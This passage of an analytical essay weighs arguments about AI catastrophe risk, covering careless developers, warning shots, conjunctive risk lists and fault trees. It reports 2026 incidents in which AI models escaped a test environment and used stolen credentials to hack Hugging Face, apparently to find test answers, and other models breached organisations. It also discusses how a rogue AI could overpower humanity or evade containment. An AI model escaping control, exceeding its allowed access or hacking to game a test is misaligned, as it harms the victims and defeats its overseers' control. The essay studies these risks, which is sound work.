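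A similar handicap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it was forced to use a Chinese model during the incident. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that guardrails can prevent network defenders from using AI models for security and forensic work. Developers add those guardrails to prevent misuse rather than misalignment, but the effect on defenders is similar.

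### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In computer security, AI helps both attackers and defenders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) that the abilities that let models carry out cyberattacks also let them analyse threats and build defences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them all in a single release of its Firefox browser. The centre also describes tests in which a model often got stuck when a network was divided into segments, so ordinary precautions still slow an AI attack.

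AI makes attackers faster too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Defenders therefore need to find each flaw first and repair it quickly, which is easier for whoever has the better model. This gives the leading developers an advantage over a careless one a few months behind, as long as the leaders are careful and share what they find.

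Biological threats may be harder to defend against than software ones. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can go from a vaccine design to millions of protected people that quickly. Good results in computer security are therefore weak evidence against Harms's hostage scenario.

### A worked example

Suppose three leading developers each have a 5% chance of failing and ten careless developers behind them each have a 40% chance, all independent of one another. On average, about four of the thirteen will fail. If every failure is decisive, humanity escapes only if all thirteen succeed, so the chance of catastrophe is

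1 − 0.95³ × 0.6¹⁰ = 99.5%

Now suppose that 60% of the leaders' failures are decisive, because few others have AI strong enough to contain theirs, but only 1% of the laggards' failures are. Each leader then has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe (60% of 5%), and each laggard has a 0.4% chance. The total becomes

1 − 0.97³ × 0.996¹⁰ = 12%

Nobody has become more careful. The developers fail just as often as before, and only the consequences differ.

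The three leaders alone would produce a risk of 8.7%, so the ten laggards add less than four points, although each is eight times as likely to fail as a leader. Halving each leader's chance of failing would cut the total risk to 8.2%, a slightly larger reduction than removing all ten laggards. Someone who believed these numbers should therefore worry more about the most careful companies than about the least careful ones.

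The conclusion depends heavily on the 1%, however. The table changes that number and keeps the others.

| Share of laggards' failures that are decisive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 100% | 99.4% |

There are no past cases to help distinguish 1% from 10%, and the difference more than triples the risk. Someone who agrees with Harms about weapons will pick a row near the bottom, and someone who agrees with Christiano will pick one near the top, even if both accept the same figures for how often developers fail.

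The chance of containing a laggard's failure also depends on whether the leaders have aligned their own AIs, which a single percentage leaves out. If alignment is too hard for everyone, no developer has an aligned AI to defend with. Suppose there is a 3% chance of this, that it always ends in catastrophe, and that each developer's overall chance of failing stays the same as before. If 1% of the laggards' other failures are decisive, the total risk is about 10%, slightly less than the original 12%. Losing every defender makes the worst case worse, but more of the remaining cases now have no failures at all, and in this example that second effect is slightly larger.

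### Failures that come one after another

The calculation above leaves out the chance to learn from a failure. Nobody can use one failure to prevent another if they all happen at once. But if they come in sequence, an early failure that isn't decisive might persuade governments to stop the developers who would have failed later.

Suppose each failure is decisive with probability 10% and prompts an effective halt with probability 30%. The other 60% of the time, development carries on until the next failure. Imagine 1,000 worlds that have just had their first one. In 100 of them it is a catastrophe, in 300 it leads to a halt, and 600 carry on. The second failure ends 60 of those 600 in catastrophe and halts another 180. At every stage there are three halts for each catastrophe, so if failures keep coming, catastrophe comes first in a quarter of the worlds:

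10% / (10% + 30%) = 25%

| Number of failures | Chance of catastrophe if they all happen at once | Chance if they come one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 25% |
| 30 | 96% | 25% |

The last column never rises above 25%, however many developers follow, because after enough failures nearly every world has already ended in a halt or a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues (2024) note more generally that sequential failures of AI systems differ from simultaneous ones.

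The risk now depends on how likely a halt is compared with a catastrophe. If a failure prompts a halt only 10% of the time, catastrophe comes first in half of cases, and at 2% it comes first in 83%. The halt also has to last and bind every developer, because a two-year pause, or one that a careless state ignores, only delays the next failure.

Later failures may also be more dangerous because the systems will be more capable. If the first failure has a 10% chance of being decisive and each later one has a 20% chance, the total rises from 25% to 34%. A failure can prompt a halt only if people hear about it soon enough to act. Several failures in the same month would leave little time for a halt, and might also be harder to contain than the same number spread over ten years.

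### Would a warning shot lead to a halt?

Soares expects governments to waste any warning shot, as he thinks they wasted Covid-19. If they won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which only a handful of academics defend, he sees little reason to expect them to restrain AI, which has visible benefits and huge businesses behind it. He also expects researchers to explain away a failure by saying the system went wrong only because it was too stupid, which would be a reason to build a smarter one.

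Carlsmith finds the comparison with virus research fairly compelling, but he points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. Suspicion of strange new technology can make people overcautious, which could help with AI. He imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before the world regains control by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. He can easily picture this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing centres.

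Soares accepts that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he doesn't expect one because he thinks few AIs would be able to cause it without also being able to cause something worse. In the sequence calculation, his view amounts to raising the 10% and lowering the 30%.

Harms points out sarcastically that countries didn't close all their nuclear plants after Chernobyl, that there have been more catastrophic failures since, and that companies are still building new plants. He and Carlsmith can both be right, because the reaction slowed nuclear power in some countries without stopping it everywhere. But a partial reaction like that wouldn't be enough for AI if a single failure can be decisive, because developers elsewhere would carry on.

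Harms lists five things that have to happen for a warning shot to save humanity. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is 33%. Bentham's Bulldog gave this stage 60%, which requires about 90% for each step. Like other conjunctive lists, Harms's is open to the complaint that its steps aren't independent, since a world that had just united to defeat a rogue AI would probably find it easier to agree on a ban.

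Harms thinks governments would more likely respond to something like an AI-made biological weapon by closing down civilian research and spending heavily on their own projects, racing one another for a technology with obvious military value. That would reduce the number of failures by removing many careless companies. But the remaining developers would be rich states near the front of the race, whose failures are the hardest to contain.

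### How people responded to the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The company had turned down some safeguards and told the models to attempt advanced hacking, but hadn't told them to attack a real company. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break in, apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

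Soares called this a warning shot, but Ortutay and colleagues report that he was unsure whether it would get the national security community's attention. Thickstun pointed out that stories about dangerous models also benefit a company that needs to raise money, because investors hear them as stories about powerful models.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. All three companies had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular. The firm told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the incidents came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told that they had no access. This is a small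 example of a common cause, and counting the three companies' incidents as three independent failures would exaggerate the evidence.

Semafor reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". OpenAI went further in the autumn. It delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, and announced a pause in training, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). These steps came from leading companies and don't bind other developers.

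Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that members of Congress quickly proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill to require independent security audits. President Trump suggested further controls but also said "I don't want to restrict". His administration had already shown in June that it could act against a single developer, when it blocked two models from Anthropic, the company with the best grade in the safety index.

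Congress moved slowly. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track another shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). In mid-November, after the Democrats had won both houses, a campaigner told Giella he hoped the next Congress would advance the Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

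The first months after the Hugging Face attack brought neither a catastrophe nor a halt. In the sequence calculation, a single failure has a 60% chance of leading to neither, so this outcome is only weak evidence that the 30% chance of a halt is too high. The incidents also did little damage compared with the disasters Soares and Carlsmith have in mind, and governments might respond very differently to a larger incident.

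In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. In November it responded by announcing an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Faster reporting would give governments more time to act between one failure and the next. The penalties will work best on companies that want to do business in Australia, and a careless developer with no interest in that market could ignore them.

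## Do lists of what must go right make the opposite mistake?

Pessimists typically make their case by listing what has to happen for humanity to survive, as in Harms's five steps from a warning shot to a lasting ban. Survival is then conjunctive, since it requires everything on the list, and catastrophe is disjunctive, since any one missing requirement is enough to cause it.

Soares, who posts online as So8res, gave a much fuller list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to somehow hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He thinks survival is the narrow target, and puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. His requirements, about fifteen in all, fall into three groups:

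- **The state of the world.** There must be some way of using an early AI, one limited enough to align, that prevents the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation must know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out, and no government may blunder into its way.
- **Technical alignment.** Alignment researchers must be central to how the AI is built. They must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a real system to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned AI until they finish.
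- **The leading organisations.** The first teams to have such an AI must care about alignment in the right way. Their managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, their staff must notice warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology or leave to start a rival.

The argument about careless developers applies to the requirement that a leading organisation have enough time. Soares thinks it very likely will only if nobody else can build such an AI for several years, or if every organisation that can is cautious and avoids putting pressure on the others. Leaks and departures also matter because they create new developers. Most of the technical requirements would remain even if there were only one developer.

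Soares gives no probability for any of these requirements, so his 90% does not come from multiplying probabilities together. He calls the list a toy model of more complicated beliefs.

### Are all the requirements necessary?

Soares did multiply probabilities in an earlier example, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In that example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is good at it. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares said these were not his own numbers; he wanted the example to show what Carlsmith's report lacked.

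Carlsmith restated his premises as a list of things going right, but any one item on that list is enough for survival. Soares objected that the list is the same calculation turned around, so it can't correct for a bias towards middling probabilities. The table shows how much the result depends on whether survival needs one item or all of them.

| Number of items, each with a 50% chance | Survival if any one is enough | Survival if all are needed |
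|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The last column shows the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If the list is long enough, an estimator who is modestly unsure about each requirement will conclude that survival is almost impossible. Assigning 90% to each of fifteen requirements gives a 21% chance of survival, and a 50% chance would require an average of about 95.5% per requirement.

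Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that it clearly isn't certain that humanity needs all three things. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If there is a 20% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%.

Soares partly agrees. In the 2022 post he writes that some requirements trade off against each other, so that a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run teams or poor coordination between countries. This can change the result a lot. Suppose humanity still needs the 20 years, but either an easy problem or a competent research culture would do. If those two are independent, survival has a chance of

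50% × (1 − 25% × 40%) = 45%

which is twice the original figure, with the same three inputs.

A commenter on the EA Forum generalized from the example, arguing that a pessimist who calls the case for catastrophe disjunctive has to show that each failure would probably be fatal even if everything else went well. The pessimist would have to argue, for instance, that a competent research community with an easy problem would still fail because it had only 19 years. The commenter doubted this. The other person in the exchange replied that there might be only two years left, which makes the shortage of time look much more serious but doesn't bear on the other two failures.

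### What counts as being safe?

Lifland makes a better case for starting from survival. Board game players often think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be confident of winning. He suggests thinking about AI the same way, by asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely from then on. One such state might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, limited but aligned AIs that watch for dangerous ones, and much more alignment research.

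He thinks a list of what must go wrong draws attention to whether one particular AI will take over. A reader who doubts this may give a low estimate without asking whether anything would stop the next developer's AI, or the one after that. Surviving to a certain date isn't enough either. If the world reached 2070 unharmed but faced a 1% risk every year afterwards, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting another century.

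Carlsmith replied that the chance of a near-ideal future is too broad a subject, because it also involves misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it is important to consider a state in which no developer will deploy an AI that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have been clearer that such a state is necessary. Lifland answered that which states would be stable is a different question from which would be ideal.

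A LessWrong user who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises argued that a good outcome also requires several things to go right, so humanity isn't necessarily safe if one of the premises is false. For example, alignment might be fairly easy, but companies that accepted even a small alignment tax might gradually lose out to those that didn't. The user also listed an AI-assisted dictatorship as a possible bad outcome, but another reader thought it shouldn't count because the AI would be doing what its owners wanted.

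Soares recommends making two conjunctive lists, one for catastrophe and one for survival, and reconciling them. If Carlsmith's 5% is right, and the three conditions in Soares's example would be enough for survival but not strictly necessary, the lists cover 5% and 22.5% of the probability. In the remaining 72.5%, at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false and at least one of Soares's conditions is missing. Treating all these cases as safe puts the risk at 5%, treating them all as fatal puts it at 77.5%, and dividing them evenly puts it at about 41%. Much of the dispute over which list to use is about these cases, and neither product contains any information about them.

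### Adding up the routes to disaster

Another way to reach a high estimate is to list the routes to disaster and add their probabilities. One EA Forum user describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which an estimator puts each of many routes slightly too high. Ten separate routes with a true probability of 2% each add up to 20%, but someone who rounds each up to 5% gets 50%. The user says people rarely write out such a sum. More often they just call the case disjunctive, and the overestimate stays implicit. Soares's post doesn't put numbers on its list, so it is hard to tell whether it has this problem.

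Adding also goes wrong when the routes overlap. Imagine 1,000 worlds. In 300 of them there is a catastrophe in which a developer cut corners, in 300 there is one in which safety tests missed the problem, and in 300 there is one in which governments reacted too late. The sum is 900, or 90%. But a single catastrophe could easily involve all of these failures. If each pair of them occurs together in 200 worlds, and all three in 150, the number of worlds with a catastrophe is

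900 − 600 + 150 = 450

so the risk is 45%. The subtraction removes the worlds that were counted twice, and the final 150 puts back those it removed once too often.

A simpler remedy is to define the routes so that they can't overlap. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. They put each scenario into the first category that fits. In one of their stories, states let fleets of drones retaliate automatically, and the machines keep fighting as people die out. That counts as killing by states, so it doesn't appear again under AI.

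Of the 1,000 worlds, this rule first counts the 300 with cut corners, then the 100 in which nobody cut corners but tests missed the problem, then the 50 in which slow government action was the only failure. These groups don't overlap, so they can be added, and the total is again 450. Timing can also keep routes from overlapping. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish extinction immediately after an AI takeover from extinction at a later date, and humanity can't go extinct at both times.

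Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must prevent all five kinds of catastrophe to survive. This is true by definition because the categories cover every possible case, so Carlsmith's objection that humanity might manage without some of the items doesn't apply to their list. But we can't infer from the list how likely any category is.

Growiec and Prettner also mention an "Anna Karenina principle", according to which there is only one way to specify the right goals for an AI and many ways to get them wrong. The number of ways to fail is weak evidence by itself that failure is likely. A word usually has one correct spelling and many wrong ones, yet most words in a newspaper are spelled correctly because writers and editors try to get them right. The chance that developers specify the right goals likewise depends on how good they are at doing so.

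### How a list changes people's estimates

People tend to find an event more likely when they see its parts. Tversky and Koehler showed this in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, people put the chance that an American death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether the totals were too high because people took a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is common. They asked each person to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's own phone number. Nobody could think the digit was a hint, but the answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

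Experts do the same. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of them considered two diagnoses and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The others were given three more diagnoses by name, and their probabilities for those three plus "none of the above" totaled 69%. In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average answers added up to 164%.

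A pull towards middling numbers would produce this pattern. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* builds on a model in which people judge a probability by imagining some examples, then adjust the answer as if they had seen a few more on each side, with and without the event. Someone who imagines ten examples and adds one on each side will never go below 1 in 12, or about 8%, even for something that appeared in none of the ten. If an event is divided into more parts, each extra part then adds about eight percentage points to the total. This is close to the result for causes of death, where two extra parts raised the total by 15 points.

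This is a reason for caution about Soares's list, because he details about fifteen ways to fail but says little about how humanity might survive anyway. Carlsmith's premises may have the opposite effect, since each one reminds readers of a way the catastrophe might not happen. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, which here would mean describing the ways humanity could survive as carefully as the ways it could fail.

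The higher total is sometimes more accurate. About nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. But the doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated every outcome compared with published figures. A detailed list can remind people of possibilities they overlooked or lead them to overestimate, and with AI there are no published figures to check which has happened.

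Putting a small number next to each part can reverse the effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied a scenario in which people have a 58% chance of catching an infection from fleas. Readers who saw both the 58% total and its breakdown into seven species at around 8% each judged infection less likely than readers who saw only the total. Most of the difference came from a minority, some of whom had averaged the seven numbers instead of adding them. Readers who mentioned the 58% when they explained their answers showed no such effect. Soares's list has no numbers to average, so the exaggeration that Tversky and Koehler found is more likely.

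### Soares on competence

Soares had accused others of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he anticipated the objection that he was now committing it himself by multiplying low chances of success that are connected. He agrees that they are connected, mainly through humanity's general competence. If people solve one of these problems, that is evidence that they can solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and he says that listing more problems can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

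He is pessimistic because he thinks this competence is low. His main example is the American government's response to Covid-19. By his account, the government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. His view would change most if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

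We can use invented numbers to see how this concession affects the list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent about AI. It has a 98% chance of meeting each requirement if it does, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of meeting any given requirement is then 63.8%.

| Number of requirements | Survival if the requirements were independent | Survival when competence connects them |
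|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 29% |
| 6 | 7% | 13% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 7% |

With fifteen requirements, the connection makes survival about 60 times more likely. Nearly all of the 7% comes from the worlds where humanity is competent, so the answer depends mostly on the 10%. Raising that to 30% would raise survival to 22%. (The lower limit that Soares describes holds strictly only if a competent humanity would be almost certain to succeed. At 98% per requirement, a longer list would continue to lower the total slowly.)

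The length of the list still matters if humanity is incompetent. With a 60% chance of getting each thing right, humanity would have almost no chance of getting all fifteen right, but a much better chance of getting three right. Someone who shared Soares's view of competence but thought only three things had to go right would put survival at 29% instead of 7%. Beyond about ten requirements, though, the incompetent worlds contribute almost nothing to the chance of survival, so adding more requirements barely lowers it. At that point a sceptic and a pessimist should argue about competence instead of the list.

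Covid-19 is one piece of evidence about that, and Soares chose it because it went badly. The microbiologists who suspended their own research in 1974 are an example on the other side. Competence probably also varies by task, so a government that mishandles testing in a pandemic might still inspect a few large AI companies reasonably well. If it does vary, the requirements are less closely connected than in the table, which lowers the chance of meeting all of them but makes it more likely that success at one task can make up for failure at another.

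### The premise that a rogue AI would win

In the comments on Soares's post, a user called titotal objected that the model relies on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would be nearly certain to defeat humanity. Titotal added that an AI might do things its developers don't want without causing human extinction.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution didn't select people for their ability to do science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in a second. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for about three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years. Only a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. Bensinger expected at least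 one early system to be capable enough to defeat humanity if alignment failed. By "early" he meant built within about five years of the first system that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science.

Bensinger accepted that the Go example proves nothing about work that needs data from the physical world. A program can play millions of games against itself, but it can't test a weapon or build a factory that way. His answer also mainly compares AI with unaided humans, not with other developers' aligned AIs.

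Even if Bensinger is right, titotal's complaint about the list stands, because the missing premise can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the risk would be 90% if a rogue AI were certain to win, but its chance of winning is 70%. The risk is then 63%, and the drop of 27 percentage points is larger than Carlsmith's whole estimate.

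## How far can the argument move a published estimate?

Carlsmith gives a probability for each of his six premises, so we can change the ones that depend on the number of developers and see how his overall estimate of 5.1% changes. The results illustrate how the calculation behaves and are not forecasts or Carlsmith's own views.

"Someone will build it anyway" bears most directly on two premises: the second, that there will be strong incentives to build these systems, and the fourth, that some deployed systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose a critic sets both to 100%, because someone will want such AI and someone will deploy it badly. The product becomes

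65% × 100% × 40% × 100% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

The critic might go on to change other premises too. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premises 2 and 4 are certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 1 is certain | 15.2% |
| Premise 5 is 80% instead of 40% | 30.4% |

The number of developers justifies only the first of these changes. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that many people would now treat the first premise as certain, but they would do so even if there were only one developer. The fifth premise, that the damage grows until people lose control, depends mostly on whether failures are decisive. No change to the other premises can raise the product above 40% while the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, stays at 40%.

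Even the first change is generous to the critic. Suppose the 65% for the fourth premise came from some number of independent developers, leaving a 35% chance that all of them avoid causing the damage. With twice as many developers of the same kind, that chance would fall to 35% × 35%, or about 12%. The premise would then rise to 88%, and the whole estimate from 5.1% to 6.9%. With three times the original number, the estimate would be 7.6%. It could never pass 7.9%, the result of making the fourth premise certain and leaving the others alone. If the developers' failures share a cause, the estimate rises more slowly.

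In his March 2022 talk, Carlsmith makes the critics' point himself, saying that with many developers "it's easier to get one person who messes up". In his report, he explains why even a known danger might not stop everyone. He imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines and plan election campaigns for the right rewards, but they would seize power given a good enough chance. He expects that some people would use them anyway, and that those who refused would lose elections and fall behind in business.

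In the talk he also gives an example that points the other way. If a cleaning robot killed the cat in every home that bought one, the maker would soon recall it, or would notice the problem before selling any. An obviously dangerous AI might likewise never reach the market. Some of his doubt about the fourth premise also comes from the possibility that the systems will be too limited to do a trillion dollars of damage, which more developers wouldn't change. If that possibility accounts for ten of the 35 points of doubt, careless developers can raise the premise's probability only to 90%, and the 9.9% becomes 8.9%.

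### Changing one premise can change the others

The table simplifies by changing some premises and leaving the rest alone, but changing one premise can affect another. In his appendix, Carlsmith lowers the third premise from 40% to 35% because he no longer assumes strong incentives. A critic might make the second premise certain by taking it to mean only that somebody will want such AI, perhaps out of curiosity. The incentives may then be weak, so 35% is the better figure for the third premise, and the 9.9% estimate falls to 8.6%.

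Making the fourth premise certain should affect the fifth. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise applies to worlds where the trillion dollars of damage has happened despite earlier warning shots, so people there have probably handled the problem badly. The critic is adding worlds that he had expected to avoid the damage, often because people responded well to those warnings. One careless developer causes a disaster there anyway, but everyone else is better prepared to stop it. Suppose the chance of losing control is only 20% in the added worlds. The fifth premise is then

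65% × 40% + 35% × 20% = 33%

and the 15.2% in the table falls to 12.5%.

Other adjustments raise the estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares says most of humanity's chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects, and that he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. If someone agrees with him and treats the first premise as certain because powerful AI is arriving early, they should also expect researchers to have less time to solve alignment. That is a reason to raise the probability of the third premise.

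The number of developers is another reason to raise the probability of the third premise. That premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that look attractive enough to deploy, and developers differ in what they find attractive. A larger group is more likely to include one who would be willing to deploy a particular unsafe system. If these two reasons together raise the premise's probability from 40% to 50%, the 15.2% estimate rises to 19%.

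### The same change to other people's numbers

Carlsmith's estimate is in the middle of a wide range, and the argument affects estimates at the two ends differently. The table shows the results of making the same changes to the superforecasters' group answers and to Kokotajlo's.

| Whose numbers | Original product | Premises 2 and 4 certain | Premises 1, 2 and 4 certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
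| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% | 15.2% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 54% | 70% |

The superforecasters' product more than quadruples, because they had given the fourth premise a probability of only 25%, but it still ends up near 1%. Kokotajlo's product rises by less than a quarter, because he already thought both premises very likely.

After all three changes, Kokotajlo's result is about 60 times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from the fifth premise, where his 95% is 19 times their 5%. The difficulty of alignment adds little, since he gives it 75% and they give it 58%. A superforecaster could accept everything the critics say about careless developers and still put the risk at about 1% if they still believed that people would stop a trillion-dollar disaster from getting worse.

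### Easy alignment, bungled by someone

So far the calculation includes only worlds where the third premise is true. When Soares mentioned catastrophes that don't fit the premises, Carlsmith listed a few kinds he could think of, including "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". A careless developer matters most in these cases, because a careful one would probably succeed.

With premises 1, 2 and 4 certain, the third premise is false 60% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that somebody causes a catastrophe in those worlds, they add

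60% × 20% = 12 percentage points

to the 15.2%, for a total of about 27%. That is more than the estimate gained from making premises 2 and 4 certain.

The 20% is hard to justify, though. It could come from multiplying a 50% chance that some developer deploys misaligned AI by a 40% chance that the failure is decisive, but 40% is Carlsmith's figure for worlds where alignment is a serious problem for everyone. In other worlds, most leading developers should have aligned AI that can help contain the misaligned AI. If only 10% of such failures are decisive, the branch adds three percentage points instead of twelve.

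How far the argument moves an estimate also depends on how easy alignment is. In the same exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives some probability to AIs that "just do what you train them to do", in which case people who don't train an AI to kill them have little to fear. Only a remarkably careless developer would fail in such a world, but a developer in a hurry could fail even where safe systems are only somewhat harder to build than unsafe ones.

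His original numbers limit how much of this risk he could have allowed for. He adds a point or two for catastrophes outside his premises. Even if all of that were for bungled alignment, the chance of catastrophe in these worlds, which have about 31% of the total probability, would be at most about 6%. A critic who puts that chance at 20% would add about six points to his 5.1% estimate, roughly doubling it without changing any of his six numbers.

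Soares mostly had in mind a different exception, in which an unsafe system that nobody found attractive is deployed by accident. More developers make this more likely too, because each has its own staff who can make mistakes and its own security that can fail.

### Trees with "and" and "or"

Adding a second branch turned Carlsmith's list into a model that combines "and" with "or", which engineers draw as a fault tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, the method comes from the nuclear industry. The analyst starts with the disaster at the top and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND gates, which need all of their inputs to happen, and OR gates, which need only one. Carlsmith's original six premises form a fault tree with a single AND gate.

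Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to AI much smarter than people. A small tree with invented numbers shows how the method handles several developers. In one branch, alignment is not much harder than the alternative, and five careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If one fails, there is a 40% chance that the other developers' AIs can't contain the damage. If they can't, there is a 50% chance that governments can't shut the system down.

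| Event | Gate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is not much harder | None | 60% |
| At least one of the five developers fails | OR | 41% |
| Both other developers and governments fail to contain it | AND | 20% |
| All three of the above, so catastrophe | AND | 4.9% |

Alignment can't be both much harder and not much harder, so this branch doesn't overlap with the 15.2% from the earlier table, and the two add up to about 20%.

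The tree also shows which changes would help most. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. This branch has five, one for each developer, and each combines that developer's failure with the two containment failures. Removing a developer removes one set and lowers the branch's probability from 4.9% to 4.1%. The government's failure is in all five sets, so halving its probability halves the branch's, to 2.5%.

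To draw the gates, an author has to settle questions that can stay vague in prose. The tree above puts containment after the OR gate, which assumes that a single attempt works against every failure or against none. If each failure needs its own independent containment attempt, the 20% belongs under each developer. Each developer then has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, and the branch rises from 4.9% to 5.8%.

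An event tree works in the other direction, starting from an event such as a loss of coolant in a reactor and following what happens as each safety system works or fails. Of 1,000 failures by careless developers, 400 would get past the other developers, and 200 of those would get past governments too. This format suits the question of containment because it puts the responses in order and makes it natural to ask how much time separates them.

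Both kinds of tree need probabilities from another source. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for choosing between policies or deciding how much risk is acceptable. A tree can also leave out links between its parts. For example, if a careless company hides its failure, other developers and governments will both hear about it late, so their failures to contain it are not independent.

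Growiec and Prettner, whose 2026 paper models AI takeover economically, suggest another link. If several transformative AIs exist at once, they expect the gaps in ability to widen as the AIs gain computing power and improve themselves, possibly until one dominates the rest. The outcome in the small tree would then depend more on whose AI comes out ahead than on how many developers fail. An aligned AI in the lead could contain the others, but if the leading AI were misaligned, its developer's failure would decide the outcome. They add that even a lasting balance between several competing AIs would be bad for human control.

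They also describe a way to lose control that doesn't require an unusually careless developer. Companies that want to keep people in charge of important decisions may have to hand those decisions to AI, because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. A tree that only covers which developer fails first would miss this, since the companies are all responding sensibly to the same pressure.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

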